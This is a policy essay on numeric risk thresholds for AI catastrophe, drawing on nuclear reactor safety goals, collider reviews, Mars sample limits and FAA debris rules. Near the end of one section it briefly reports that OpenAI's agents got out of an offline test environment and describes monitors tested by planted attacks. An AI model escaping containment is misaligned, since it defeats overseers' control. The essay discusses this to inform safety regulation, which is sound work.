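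When a risk causes 8,000 separate deaths a year, we know that people will die but not who, whereas with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, we know who would die but the event will probably not happen. Knowing who the victims would be does not seem to matter much here, since each person's risk is the same.

Contractualists, who follow a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judge a policy by whether any individual could reasonably reject the principle behind it. They compare complaints one person at a time instead of adding them up. Some contractualists consider each person's prospects before the outcome is known. For them, a policy that shortens everyone's life expectancy by a day but brings medicines that add a month is easy to justify. This is true whether people would die separately or together, because each person's prospects are the same in both cases.

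Other contractualists consider the complaints people would have once the outcome is known. If 8 billion people each face a separate one-in-a-million annual risk of death, about 8,000 will die each year, and each of them will lose far more than anyone else gains. Critics object that this reasoning would also forbid air travel, which is almost certain to kill somebody eventually. The result is odder still for a one-in-a-million annual risk of extinction, because there are no victims in all but one year in a million. Contractualists who discount complaints by the chance that anyone will have one will therefore object far less to the extinction risk than to the separate deaths. Their theory is poorly suited to judging extinction because it does not count the total loss, which is the main feature of that harm.

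### People who would never be born

Derek Parfit, another philosopher, compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because survivors of the smaller war could eventually rebuild, and civilisation might then last for a very long time.

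If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives. An annual extinction risk of one in a million would then mean an expected loss of 100 million future lives a year, compared with 8,000 present ones. Separate deaths would prevent some births too, but the population could recover.

Many philosophers deny that never existing harms anyone, and contractualists in particular have trouble explaining who would have a complaint. A person can still regret the end of music, science or a family line without believing that unborn people have a right to live. There is also the practical objection that if 100 trillion future lives count in full, a developer could justify almost any sacrifice today by claiming that its product slightly reduces some other extinction risk.

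The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated the benefit of preventing extinction in 2100 without counting future generations. He valued each of 12 billion lives at $28 million, a deliberately high figure meant to reflect the horror of the event, for a total of $336 quadrillion. If the probability of extinction that year were one in a million, this method would justify spending up to $336 billion to remove the risk. At $8 million a life, closer to what US regulators use, the limit would be $96 billion. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore support large spending on unlikely catastrophes, provided that someone can estimate the probability.

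### Nobody left to compensate

After a plane crash, the victims' families can claim compensation from the airline, and in some countries so can people who develop cancer after working with radiation. The money supports the families of those who die, and the prospect of paying it gives companies a reason to be careful. If everyone died, nobody would be left to receive compensation or to enforce it.

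Compensation would fail well before a disaster killed everyone. At $8 million a life, a disaster that killed 8 million people would create claims of $64 trillion, more than any company could pay. A developer that expects to go bankrupt in any large enough disaster has little financial reason to prevent the largest ones. Insurance would not solve the problem, because no insurer could hold enough money to pay for one event that killed millions of its customers. An insurer can plan for 8,000 separate deaths a year because the total will seldom vary by more than about 2 percent.

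People could instead receive benefits from the technology in advance. HSE reasons this way about electricity, which exposes each person in Britain to a risk of death of roughly one in a million a year but saves many more lives through light, heat and medical equipment. The argument is weaker for AI because people may face the risk without benefiting. A farmer who has never used AI faces the same risk of extinction as a developer's largest shareholder, but may have received nothing in return.

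## Numeric levels set before there was an accident record

Regulators have sometimes set a numeric risk level for a hazard before it had done any harm. They did so for nuclear reactors, and scientists have done so for a few projects that people feared might damage the whole world. An AI regulator without an accident record faces the same problem. The earlier levels were only as reliable as what their makers used in place of accident frequencies.

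### Early guesses about reactors

In 1950, before any nuclear power station existed, a committee of experts worried about the US government's plutonium-producing reactors. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), a one-in-a-million probability of disaster would have dispelled the committee's concerns, but nobody could show that a disaster was that unlikely. A 1957 government study estimated that a bad accident at a power reactor could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million a year for each reactor. It admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

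Early calculations were no better. For an update in the mid-1960s, one contractor used the limited operating data to estimate the risk of a major accident at as high as 1 in 500 for each year a reactor ran. A second estimate, based on judgment and data on failed parts, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 20 trillion. The commission's staff considered the estimates useless, and the commission did not publish the update.

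General Electric claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when needed were below 1 in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. During this dispute, the commission's staff wrote down an informal goal of 1 in a million for a major accident and 1 in 10 million for any single way it could happen. Wellock points out that verifying such goals would have taken generations of operating experience.

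### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to try again with a much larger team. Its successor as regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). By then, American commercial reactors of the kinds he examined had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record could show only that the yearly rate of core melts was below about 1 in 67 per reactor. Rasmussen estimated 1 in 20,000, about 300 times lower than that limit.

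The team based the lower figure on failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves and error rates for operators and maintenance crews, since these failures were common enough to count. It entered the rates into event trees and fault trees, methods that AI analysts now borrow. To estimate deaths, it used 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data. The study put the chance of an accident with at least 1,000 early deaths at 1 in 100 million a year for each reactor, or 1 in a million a year for 100 reactors. This was the same as its figure for a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American city.

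Rasmussen's team conceded that it had "no way of proving" that it had found every route to an accident. But it had better grounds for confidence than most analysts, because a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, and physicists knew what makes fuel melt. Any scenario the team had missed would still have to overheat the fuel to cause a large release.

Critics attacked the study. Its summary compared the new estimates with well-documented risks, such as plane crashes, and the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) acknowledges that the summary's confident tone obscured how uncertain the estimates were. The NRC withdrew part of its support in January 1979. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

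The Three Mile Island accident restored the reputation of Rasmussen's study. In 1973, before doing much of the detailed work, Rasmussen had roughly estimated the chance of a core melt with serious health consequences at one in a million. The study's draft a year later put the chance of any core melt at 1 in 17,000. It attributed most of the risk to small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems, and much less to the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. In the accident, a stuck valve let coolant escape and the operators misread what was happening. By counting failed parts, the study had corrected the experts' view of where the danger lay, whether or not its final probability was accurate.

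### A goal based on ordinary deaths

The study left open how much risk was acceptable. The NRC adopted safety goals in 1986, after its advisory committee proposed a first set, two workshops debated the options, and the staff tried out a draft for two years. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

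The *Reactor Safety Study* gives the accident risk for 1969 as 1 in 1,600 a year, so 0.1 percent of it would be 1 in 1.6 million. Deriving this figure did not require a reactor accident, because the 1 in 1,600 came from counted deaths and the 0.1 percent was a policy judgment that a plant's neighbours would have no special reason for concern at that level. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes a different proposal, by Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, for an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and a design target of 1 in 100 million.

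An AI regulator could copy the NRC's method now and set a goal of 0.1 percent of some familiar risk. A lack of accident data makes it only slightly harder to choose a number, but much harder to show that a particular plant or AI model meets it.

The NRC recognised some of that difficulty. In its 1983 draft, it proposed that a large core melt should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, but it dropped this from the final policy. Its advisory committee brought the figure back in 1987 as an objective for all but a few existing plants, and many countries now use the frequency of core damage as their main safety goal. The NRC also said that the goals did not replace its ordinary regulations and could not be the sole basis for licensing a plant. It left sabotage out of the 1983 draft because there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases."

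### Counting the meltdowns

Power reactors have since built up a small accident record. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core melts in power reactors by the end of 2011: Dumfries, Scotland, in 1967, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The world's power reactors had by then run for 14,766 reactor-years, which gives about one melt every 3,700 reactor-years. Because there were so few events, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from one melt in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548.

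Other sources count reactor accidents differently. Rose and Sweeting count the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima as one event because a single earthquake and tsunami caused them. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, lists only the three famous accidents. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten events with core damage, many of them at experimental reactors, and the chapter *General Conclusions* counts eleven.

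| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | Over 20,000 | Below 1 in 6,700 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 6 | 14,766 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | About 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |

The rates differ by a factor of about five. Counting ten accidents probably overstates the rate for today's power stations, because the ten include accidents at experimental reactors, while the years of operation apparently leave those reactors out. Counting Fukushima as three accidents gives a fair average for each reactor, but the usual confidence interval assumes that accidents are independent, and these three were not. The first rate in the table may be about 1.5 times the 1-in-10,000 objective, and every other rate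 is at least 2.7 times the objective.

At Rasmussen's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the expected number of core melts worldwide by the end of 2011 was 0.74. There had been four, and the chance of four or more at that rate was about 1 in 145. Leaving out the Scottish accident reduces the count to three, and the chance of three or more was still only about 1 in 26. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies have found that the industry's method dramatically underestimates the risk.

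Rasmussen's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years was for American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. By the end of 2011, American reactors had run for 3,731 reactor-years with one melt. If his estimate was right, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 17 percent, so the American record gives little reason to either reject or believe it. The strongest evidence against it comes from including Fukushima, whose reactors were similar to some in the United States.

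Safety may also have improved. Rose and Sweeting looked at lesser accidents, which are common enough to show a trend. In the longer of their two lists, the rate fell from 1 accident in 100 reactor-years in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010. The shorter list showed no clear improvement after the earliest years. Uneven reporting may also distort the data. The United States had 54 known accidents, while the rate in other countries implied about 15, and Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether its reactors failed more often or its accidents were better reported.

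Reactors worldwide have run for more than 5,000 reactor-years since 2011 without another core melt. This is encouraging but weak evidence that melts have become rarer, because even at the old rate of one per 3,700 reactor-years, there was about a 1 in 4 chance of having none in that period.

### Too few reactors and too many designs

Confirming Rasmussen's estimate with 95 percent confidence would take 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or about 136 years for today's fleet of some 440 reactors. Predicted melt frequencies for newer designs are far lower. Westinghouse, for example, calculated 1 core melt in 2.4 million reactor-years for its AP1000 (Downer and Ramana, 2020, *Empires built on sand*). Confirming that figure would take about 16,000 years without a melt, even if every reactor in the world fleet were an AP1000.

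Downer attributes the safety of airliners to their stable designs and long service records, and argues that reactors have neither. Reactors differ in cooling method and design generation, and builders adapt even nominally identical plants to local earthquake and flood risks. One reactor's record therefore provides limited evidence about another's.

Nuclear experts have used differences between reactor designs to explain accidents away. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists "we don't build our reactors that way" among the common responses to an accident abroad. Downer replies that if a meltdown in a different design is irrelevant, so are all the years in which different designs ran safely, which leaves hardly any record.

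Downer concludes that nobody can check the predictions, even for the longest-serving reactors. He is right that they can't be confirmed, but a handful of meltdowns can show that they were too low on average, as he partly accepts in a footnote. The meltdowns can't show which reactor's prediction was wrong, so each operator can go on believing that its own was right.

New designs make the problem worse. The AP1000 cools itself in an emergency by gravity and natural air flow, without outside power. This protects against the kind of power loss that led to the Fukushima meltdowns, but it also gives up decades of experience with pumps. Critics worried that the air openings in its shield building could make a leak more serious. If the AP1000's analysis has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the true rate in that case is the historical 1 in 3,700, the overall risk is about seven times the predicted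 one.

Relying on untested numbers can itself do harm. Downer and Ramana argue that officials treat very low probabilities as established facts and then neglect to prepare for an accident. They write that American emergency plans cover evacuation and medicine for minor leaks but not for more serious ones. Before 1975, American studies had examined the consequences of a disaster as well as its likelihood. If an AI developer claimed a one-in-a-million risk, governments could likewise use that figure to justify no longer planning for a catastrophe.

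### Was nuclear power once as new as AI?

The OECD summary records a reply at the 2025 Paris summit that nuclear power was once new too. The reply was fair, because the committee of 1950 had no operating power reactors to study.

But discussion did not quickly produce a usable number. The NRC adopted its goals 36 years after that committee met, and by then the core at Three Mile Island had already melted. The earliest figures came from polls of experts and from calculations that disagreed by a factor of trillions. AI researchers who answer surveys about catastrophe are in roughly the same position as the experts polled in 1957. Nuclear engineers moved beyond polling because they collected failure rates for thousands of parts and because the worst accidents in their machine all passed through one physical event. Time alone would not give AI researchers comparable failure rates or a single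 event to analyze.

### Setting fire to the air

In 1942, physicists designing the atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would spread around the world. In the version of the story that MIRI's reliability engineer quotes, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, supposedly decided to leave if the probability of this was above 3 in a million. The engineer points out that a 5 percent chance of extinction from AI would be about four orders of magnitude higher.

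The evidence for the story is weak. It originated in a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote after interviewing Compton in 1959, fourteen years after the first bomb test. In her account, the physicists calculated a probability slightly below 3 in a million, but no known calculation from the project contains such a figure. Compton's memoir, published three years before the article, describes the fear of ignition but doesn't give the number. Hans Bethe, who had checked the physics in 1942, later rejected Buck's account and said ignition had been impossible. The limit is better treated as an anecdote than as a precedent for regulators.

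The physicists relied mainly on an energy balance for safety. A Los Alamos report from 1946 compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. It concluded that the losses would exceed the gains at any temperature, so the reaction would die out. This kind of argument is powerful because it covers every way the reaction might start, including ways nobody has thought of. The report still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

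That caution was justified. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons from a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo and got 15. The physical laws they used were sound, but they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Fallout from the unexpectedly large explosion contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

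Particle colliders raised a similar fear. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, some people worried that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger. CERN, the European physics laboratory, later commissioned reviews of its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), where the main worry was microscopic black holes.

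The reviewers had both theoretical reasons to dismiss the two dangers and evidence from a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years, often with more energy than a collider can produce. CERN's 2008 review calculated that these collisions had already amounted to about 100,000 LHC research programmes on Earth and about 10³¹ in the visible universe.

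The Earth's survival alone gives too weak a bound on the risk. By the rule of three, 100,000 harmless trials show only that the risk of one programme is below about 1 in 33,000, which would allow 240,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. The survival of the stars gives a far lower bound. It also avoids the problem that no one would have lived to record the Earth's destruction, since astronomers can see whether distant stars survive.

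The natural collisions also had to resemble those in a collider. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay inside it. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. These stars have survived, which is evidence that a black hole trapped inside the Earth would not destroy it.

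The physicist Adrian Kent thought in 2004 that the early reviewers had accepted bounds that were too weak. One team had used astronomical evidence to put the risk from strangelets below 1 in 50 million, which meant up to 120 expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people. The most cautious bound from the laboratory's own reviewers meant up to 60,000. Kent argued that consistency with radiation policy would require a risk of no more than about 1 in a quadrillion a year. The reviewers had calculated the lowest bound they could demonstrate, without a regulator's limit to compare it with.

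### Samples from Mars

Planners of missions to bring rocks back from Mars had a risk limit but no estimate of harm. In 2012 a European Science Foundation study group recommended that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle larger than 0.01 micrometres, which is smaller than most viruses, should stay below one in a million. Nobody knows whether Mars has life, or whether that life could infect anything on Earth.

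The group avoided that question by limiting the release instead of the harm. Any escape counts as a failure under the criterion, so engineers can work on seals, heat shields and landings, for which they have test data. For example, designers of one planned return capsule left out the parachute because the capsule had to survive a hard landing anyway in case the parachute failed.

Meteorites from Mars, the natural analogue here, have been falling to Earth for billions of years without any known harm. But they are much weaker evidence of safety than cosmic rays are for colliders, because most of them spent hundreds of thousands of years or more exposed to radiation in space, while a capsule would make the trip in months. The one-in-a-million level is a cautious convention that biologists could not have derived from data, and it remains untested because no mission has yet brought samples back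 from Mars.

### What AI has in place of frequencies

These numbers had support from well-tested physics, component failure data, and natural events similar enough to count as trials.

Physical laws offer little help in bounding the risk from AI. An energy balance could rule out a burning atmosphere because fire needs energy, however it starts. Physics sets some limits on AI too, since every copy of a model needs chips and electricity, and an analyst could calculate how many copies a data centre can run. But no known law limits what those copies could persuade people to do, or what software flaws they could find. A theory of how training produces a model's goals might one day support a general argument about its behaviour, but researchers do not yet have such a theory.

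Natural analogues help with parts of some scenarios. Past epidemics give a rough idea of how many people an engineered virus might kill once it was spreading, but not of how often an AI model would help someone to release it. Loss of control has no analogue comparable to the cosmic rays used in collider safety reviews. Humans displaced many other species, but that is a single case with a different kind of mind, and a collider review that relied on one comparable collision would not have been convincing.

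Component data are the most promising of the three. Developers can plant attacks and count how many their monitors miss, or measure how often an agent breaks out of a test environment. They can also estimate error rates for human reviewers, much as Rasmussen's team did for reactor operators. MIRI's engineer complains that assessors in older industries usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models, while AI companies have benchmarks. Companies could narrow that gap by collecting and sharing failure rates for their safeguards.

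AI analysts would find it harder to combine failure rates, because a criminal or a capable model might strike just when a backup has failed. Reactor analysts had an easier task partly because the NRC's safety goals excluded sabotage. For AI, deliberate action by people or by the model accounts for much of the danger, so a calculation that excluded it would miss many of the worst cases.

The same difficulty affects a limit on escape like the one for Mars samples. A developer could promise that the chance of a model getting out of its test environment is below some figure, and could test the barriers one by one. But a model, unlike Martian dust, can search for gaps in the barriers, and OpenAI's agents got out of an offline test environment in July 2026. The limit would also apply only until the model's release, when the developer deliberately gives millions of people access to it.

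## What a numeric level can still do without accident data

The NRC adopted its safety goals but did not make them the sole basis for licensing a reactor. It could still use them because a numeric risk level can serve at least four purposes, some of which do not require a reliable estimate of the risk.

### Four jobs for one number

A regulator can use a number as a test of compliance and refuse permission to anyone whose estimated or measured risk exceeds it. Engineers can use it as a design target and work out detailed requirements from it, as they did when they divided aviation's accident rate among 100 failure conditions. A government can publish it to state how much risk society accepts. A rule can also use it to assign the burden of proof, by requiring either the developer to show that a risk is below the number or someone else to show that it is above.

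If the limit on catastrophe risk is 1 in 10,000 a year and good-faith estimates range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10, a compliance test can't show whether an AI system meets the limit, because the limit lies inside that range. Regulators can't limit a measurable quantity instead, because AI has no equivalent of the coefficient that converts radiation dose into cancer risk.

A lack of accident data matters less for a design target, because designers often need only to compare one part of a system with another. If analysts overestimate the risk from every route to a cyberattack by the same factor of 100, they will still rank the safeguards correctly, but they won't know whether the whole system meets the target.

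Publicly stating a limit on acceptable risk doesn't require an estimate of the actual risk. A government could declare that it will not accept a yearly chance above 1 in a million of an AI event that kills a million people. That would be a value judgment, and its meaning wouldn't depend on how high the true risk was.

The burden of proof matters more as the estimates get less reliable. When the evidence can't show whether a model's risk is above or below 1 in 10,000, the developer can release the model if critics have to show that the risk is higher, but not if the developer has to show that it is lower.

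### Informing decisions without determining them

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They want risk thresholds to inform these decisions but not to determine them until risk estimates become more reliable.

A numeric risk level can have consequences even if it only informs decisions. A company whose estimate exceeded that level might have to pay for further tests by outsiders, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. But the company could keep a capability threshold that seems too lax by its own estimates if it had good reason to distrust them. This is the weak point of the proposal, because a company can almost always find reasons to distrust an estimate of AI risk.

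One argument for risk thresholds is that capability thresholds measure what a model can do but not how likely anyone is to misuse it. A company that relies on capability alone may be far stricter about hacking than about biology without intending to be. Measuring both risks in expected deaths would expose the difference. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide it is acceptable. And because a risk limit leaves the choice of safeguards open, regulators do not have to prescribe techniques that may soon be obsolete.

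The main argument against a numeric risk threshold is that nobody can yet estimate the risk of AI catastrophe reliably. Part of the problem is that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers. Critics also object that a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose technology or answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already face this problem and do not hold people liable for everything they help to cause. A regulator could limit the threshold to large harms from single events where no other company could be held accountable.

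Setting a threshold also means deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be. Some proponents of thresholds see this as a reason to start early, because companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model. These proponents would prefer regulators to decide, since the companies do not bear most of the harm.

### From a limit to a threshold

An invented example shows how a risk limit can produce a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may raise the annual chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people by at most 1 in 10,000. An analyst examines one route, in which untrained people use the model to make a virus. The analyst guesses that one group a year seriously tries, that 1 in 10 such groups gets past the model's safeguards, and that a working virus has a 1 in 20 chance of killing 1,000 people.

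If the model's help raises a group's chance of making the virus by *u*, the added yearly risk is

1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × *u* = 0.005*u*.

To stay within the limit, *u* must not exceed 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The company would then set its capability threshold at the test score where laboratory trials show a 2-point rise in success. A model that reached this threshold could still go on sale with better safeguards. If only 1 group in 100 could get past them, the permitted rise would be 20 points.

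The weakest input is probably the number of groups that try. The table shows what happens if that number is ten times lower or higher, and how large a trial must be to have a good chance of detecting the permitted rise, assuming that 6 percent of novices succeed unaided.

| Groups that try | Permitted rise in success | People needed in each half of a trial |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 20 points | About 50 |
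| One a year | 2 points | About 2,500 |
| Ten a year | 0.2 points | About 225,000 |

In the last row, no practical trial could show whether a model had crossed the threshold. If each of the analyst's three guesses could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the permitted rise could be off by a factor of 1,000, or by about 50 if the errors were independent. The regulator would also have to divide the limit among all the routes to such an attack, which would make each threshold stricter.

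The calculation is still useful as a design exercise. It shows that making the safeguards ten times harder to get past would reduce risk as much as cutting the number of attackers tenfold, and that better intelligence about attackers could change the threshold more than another round of model tests.

### Three rules for a wide range of estimates

A regulator may have to decide on a new model before anyone can narrow the estimates of its risk. Suppose six experts estimate the yearly chance that the model will cause a catastrophe that kills millions, and their answers are 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in a million. The limit is 1 in 10,000.

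| Rule | Figure to compare with the limit | What would permit release |
|---|---|---|
| Use the mean | About 1 in 50 | Giving the 1-in-10 estimate a weight below 1 in 1,000, and little weight to the other high ones |
| Use the upper bound | 1 in 10 | Ruling out every estimate above 1 in 10,000 |
| Refuse until the range narrows | None | Bringing the highest and lowest estimates closer together |

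All three rules block the release, but they can give different answers under a looser limit. With a limit of 1 in 20, the rule based on the mean would permit the release, while the rule based on the upper bound would still block it.

A regulator can reasonably use the mean if it wants to minimise expected harm and has good reasons for the weight given to each expert. But the highest estimate accounts for 90 percent of this mean. The result also depends on the type of mean used, since averaging the orders of magnitude would give about 1 in 3,200, roughly 60 times lower.

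Using the upper bound of the risk estimates suits irreversible harms, for which Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety. It also gives developers a strong incentive to pay for research that could rule out the worst case. But it gives a veto to whoever offers the highest estimate, so the regulator needs a way to decide which estimates to count.

Waiting for the range to narrow has a different flaw, because a narrow range can still be too high. Estimates between 1 in 20 and 1 in 10 are close together, but all of them are alarming. The regulator would also keep waiting if estimates ran from 1 in a trillion to 1 in a million, even though all of them are below the limit. Permitting release only when the whole range is below the limit would fix this flaw, but the regulator would then be using the upper bound again.

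Waiting for evidence can also take a long time. The forecasters who disagreed most about extinction did not expect news before 2030 to resolve much of their disagreement. A delay postpones the technology's benefits, and competitors outside the regulator's reach may continue. Some of the missing evidence comes only from use, so the regulator might learn more from a limited release than from a delay.

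In *Robust Decision Making*, a method from climate and disaster planning, analysts test each option against many possible futures rather than choosing a single figure. They look for an option that performs acceptably in most of those futures. For example, they might find that restricting a model to vetted users gives up little benefit if the danger is small and prevents much of the harm if the danger is large. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that such methods remain largely untested for frontier AI.

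### What the EU and companies have written down

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) on general-purpose AI (GPAI) takes an approach close to the one Koessler and colleagues recommend. Measure 4.1 requires developers who sign the code to set measurable tiers for each major risk they identify. The tiers must be defined by what a model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Developers may also add risk estimates.

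Developers must also explain why the tiers keep the risk acceptable, and apply a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, abilities the tests missed, and safeguards that people get around. Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed with a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable.

The code does not contain a numeric risk level. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words such as "moderate" or "critical". They must also show that the risk is acceptable, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they choose for themselves how much risk to accept. They have to choose in advance, so they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release.

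Developers can also comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

Companies' safety frameworks are even vaguer about how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria. The highest score for defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, was Meta's 22 percent, followed by OpenAI's 16 and xAI's 13.

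Some frameworks put numbers on severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse of its models. Google DeepMind wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part. None of the twelve companies combined a severity with a probability. A severity alone cannot serve as a limit, because any capable model has some chance of contributing to 100 deaths.

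The scores measure what companies have published. A company might be more careful in private, but outsiders can hold it only to what it has written down. Some of the researchers also helped write the risk-management scheme behind the criteria, which calls for explicit tolerances.

Some later versions of the frameworks are weaker. Google DeepMind's second version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerously fast AI research, but its third mentions only a substantial acceleration. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. The third version of Anthropic's policy, which appeared while Stelling and colleagues were finishing their study, dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Of the three companies, only Anthropic published a long explanation of its reasons.

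### False precision and low estimates

Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. The FAA dealt with a mild form of this problem in 2016, when it changed its risk limits for rocket launches. It had set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each allowing 30 expected casualties per million launches, and it replaced them with a combined limit of 1 per 10,000. The old limits added up to 0.9 per 10,000, so the permitted risk hardly changed, but the agency thought a single digit better reflected the uncertainty in the calculations.

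AI regulators could similarly state risks as powers of ten, or as ranges, which would still be clearer than words such as "moderate".

A numeric limit also gives a developer a reason to produce an estimate just below it, and a low estimate is easy to defend because so much of it depends on judgment. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and having different people estimate each step. For a biological attack, separate assessors could estimate how much a model helps with each of five stages, from having the idea to releasing the weapon.

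Dividing the work among several assessors makes it harder for any one of them to steer the result, but it does not remove a bias they all share. If each of the five halved their estimate to be helpful, the product would be 32 times too low. Regulators may therefore need to make their own estimates, which would take considerable staff and expertise.

A company can also make its risk look small by choosing a convenient comparison. Several frameworks judge a model by how much risk it adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Ziosi and colleagues cite the concern that total risk could then rise without anyone noticing. If each new model could be 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one already on sale, the 25th could be almost eleven times as risky as the riskiest model at the start. A fixed level would prevent this if regulators could estimate total risk well enough to apply it.

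### The FAA's limit on flights near falling debris

A fixed level also protects people only while the regulator keeps it. Before a rocket launch or re-entry, the FAA marks out areas where falling debris could hit an aircraft. Its *Application of the Acceptable Level of Risk to Space Missions* (2024) sets out the criteria for accepting this risk. No aircraft may cross the most dangerous parts of these areas, but the agency used to let up to 6,412 a year cross the outer parts. *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026) reports that this cap gave the FAA 95 percent confidence that debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years.

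Those figures imply a risk of about 1 in 10 million per crossing, or one fatal accident in roughly 1,600 years at the full cap. No regulator could have measured such a low rate by counting accidents. If ten times as many aircraft crossed at the same risk per crossing, the chance of 80 years without a fatal accident would fall from 95 percent to about 60 percent.

On 8 June 2026, the FAA's Executive Safety Council removed the cap in a memo, four days before the rocket company SpaceX listed its shares. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to launch its largest rocket, Starship, up to 10,000 times a year by 2030. The explosion of an earlier Starship in 2025 had shown how debris could endanger aircraft. Head, whose article appeared almost four months after the policy change, describes the change as quiet.

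Stating the cap as a number helped the public, because a reporter could explain exactly what the FAA had given up. That would have been difficult if the agency had promised only to keep the risk low. But the change had already taken effect by the time readers learned of it. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in November the agency announced proposals on aborted flights and re-entry risks ahead of a wider overhaul in 2027. A government that set a risk level for AI could require this kind of advance notice, with reasons, before anyone relaxed the level.

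### Prohibitions instead of probabilities

When the FAA dropped its cap, it kept the outright ban on crossing the most dangerous areas. That gives some support to people who prefer banning certain acts to arguing about probabilities. For example, a law could forbid the release of any model that can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. A developer could not get around such a law by lowering an estimate of how often people would try. Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe has the same advantage.

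Prohibitions work best when inspectors can easily tell whether someone has broken them. Radar can show whether an aircraft has entered a closed area, but checking whether a model can guide a novice requires the same imperfect tests that capability thresholds depend on. A broad ban on helping with virology would be easier to enforce, but would also stop a model from helping to develop vaccines. Lawmakers would still have to consider likelihood when judging which acts are dangerous enough to forbid. A ban also gives no guidance on how much to spend on making permitted models safer.

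A prohibition also does not necessarily last longer than a numeric level. Anthropic's commitment to pause was a kind of prohibition, and the company removed it. The FAA's ban may have survived partly because keeping aircraft out of a few small areas costs airlines and rocket companies relatively little. How long either kind of rule lasts probably depends more on who can change it and what they stand to gain than on whether it contains a probability.

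## Safety institutions that do not depend on accident statistics

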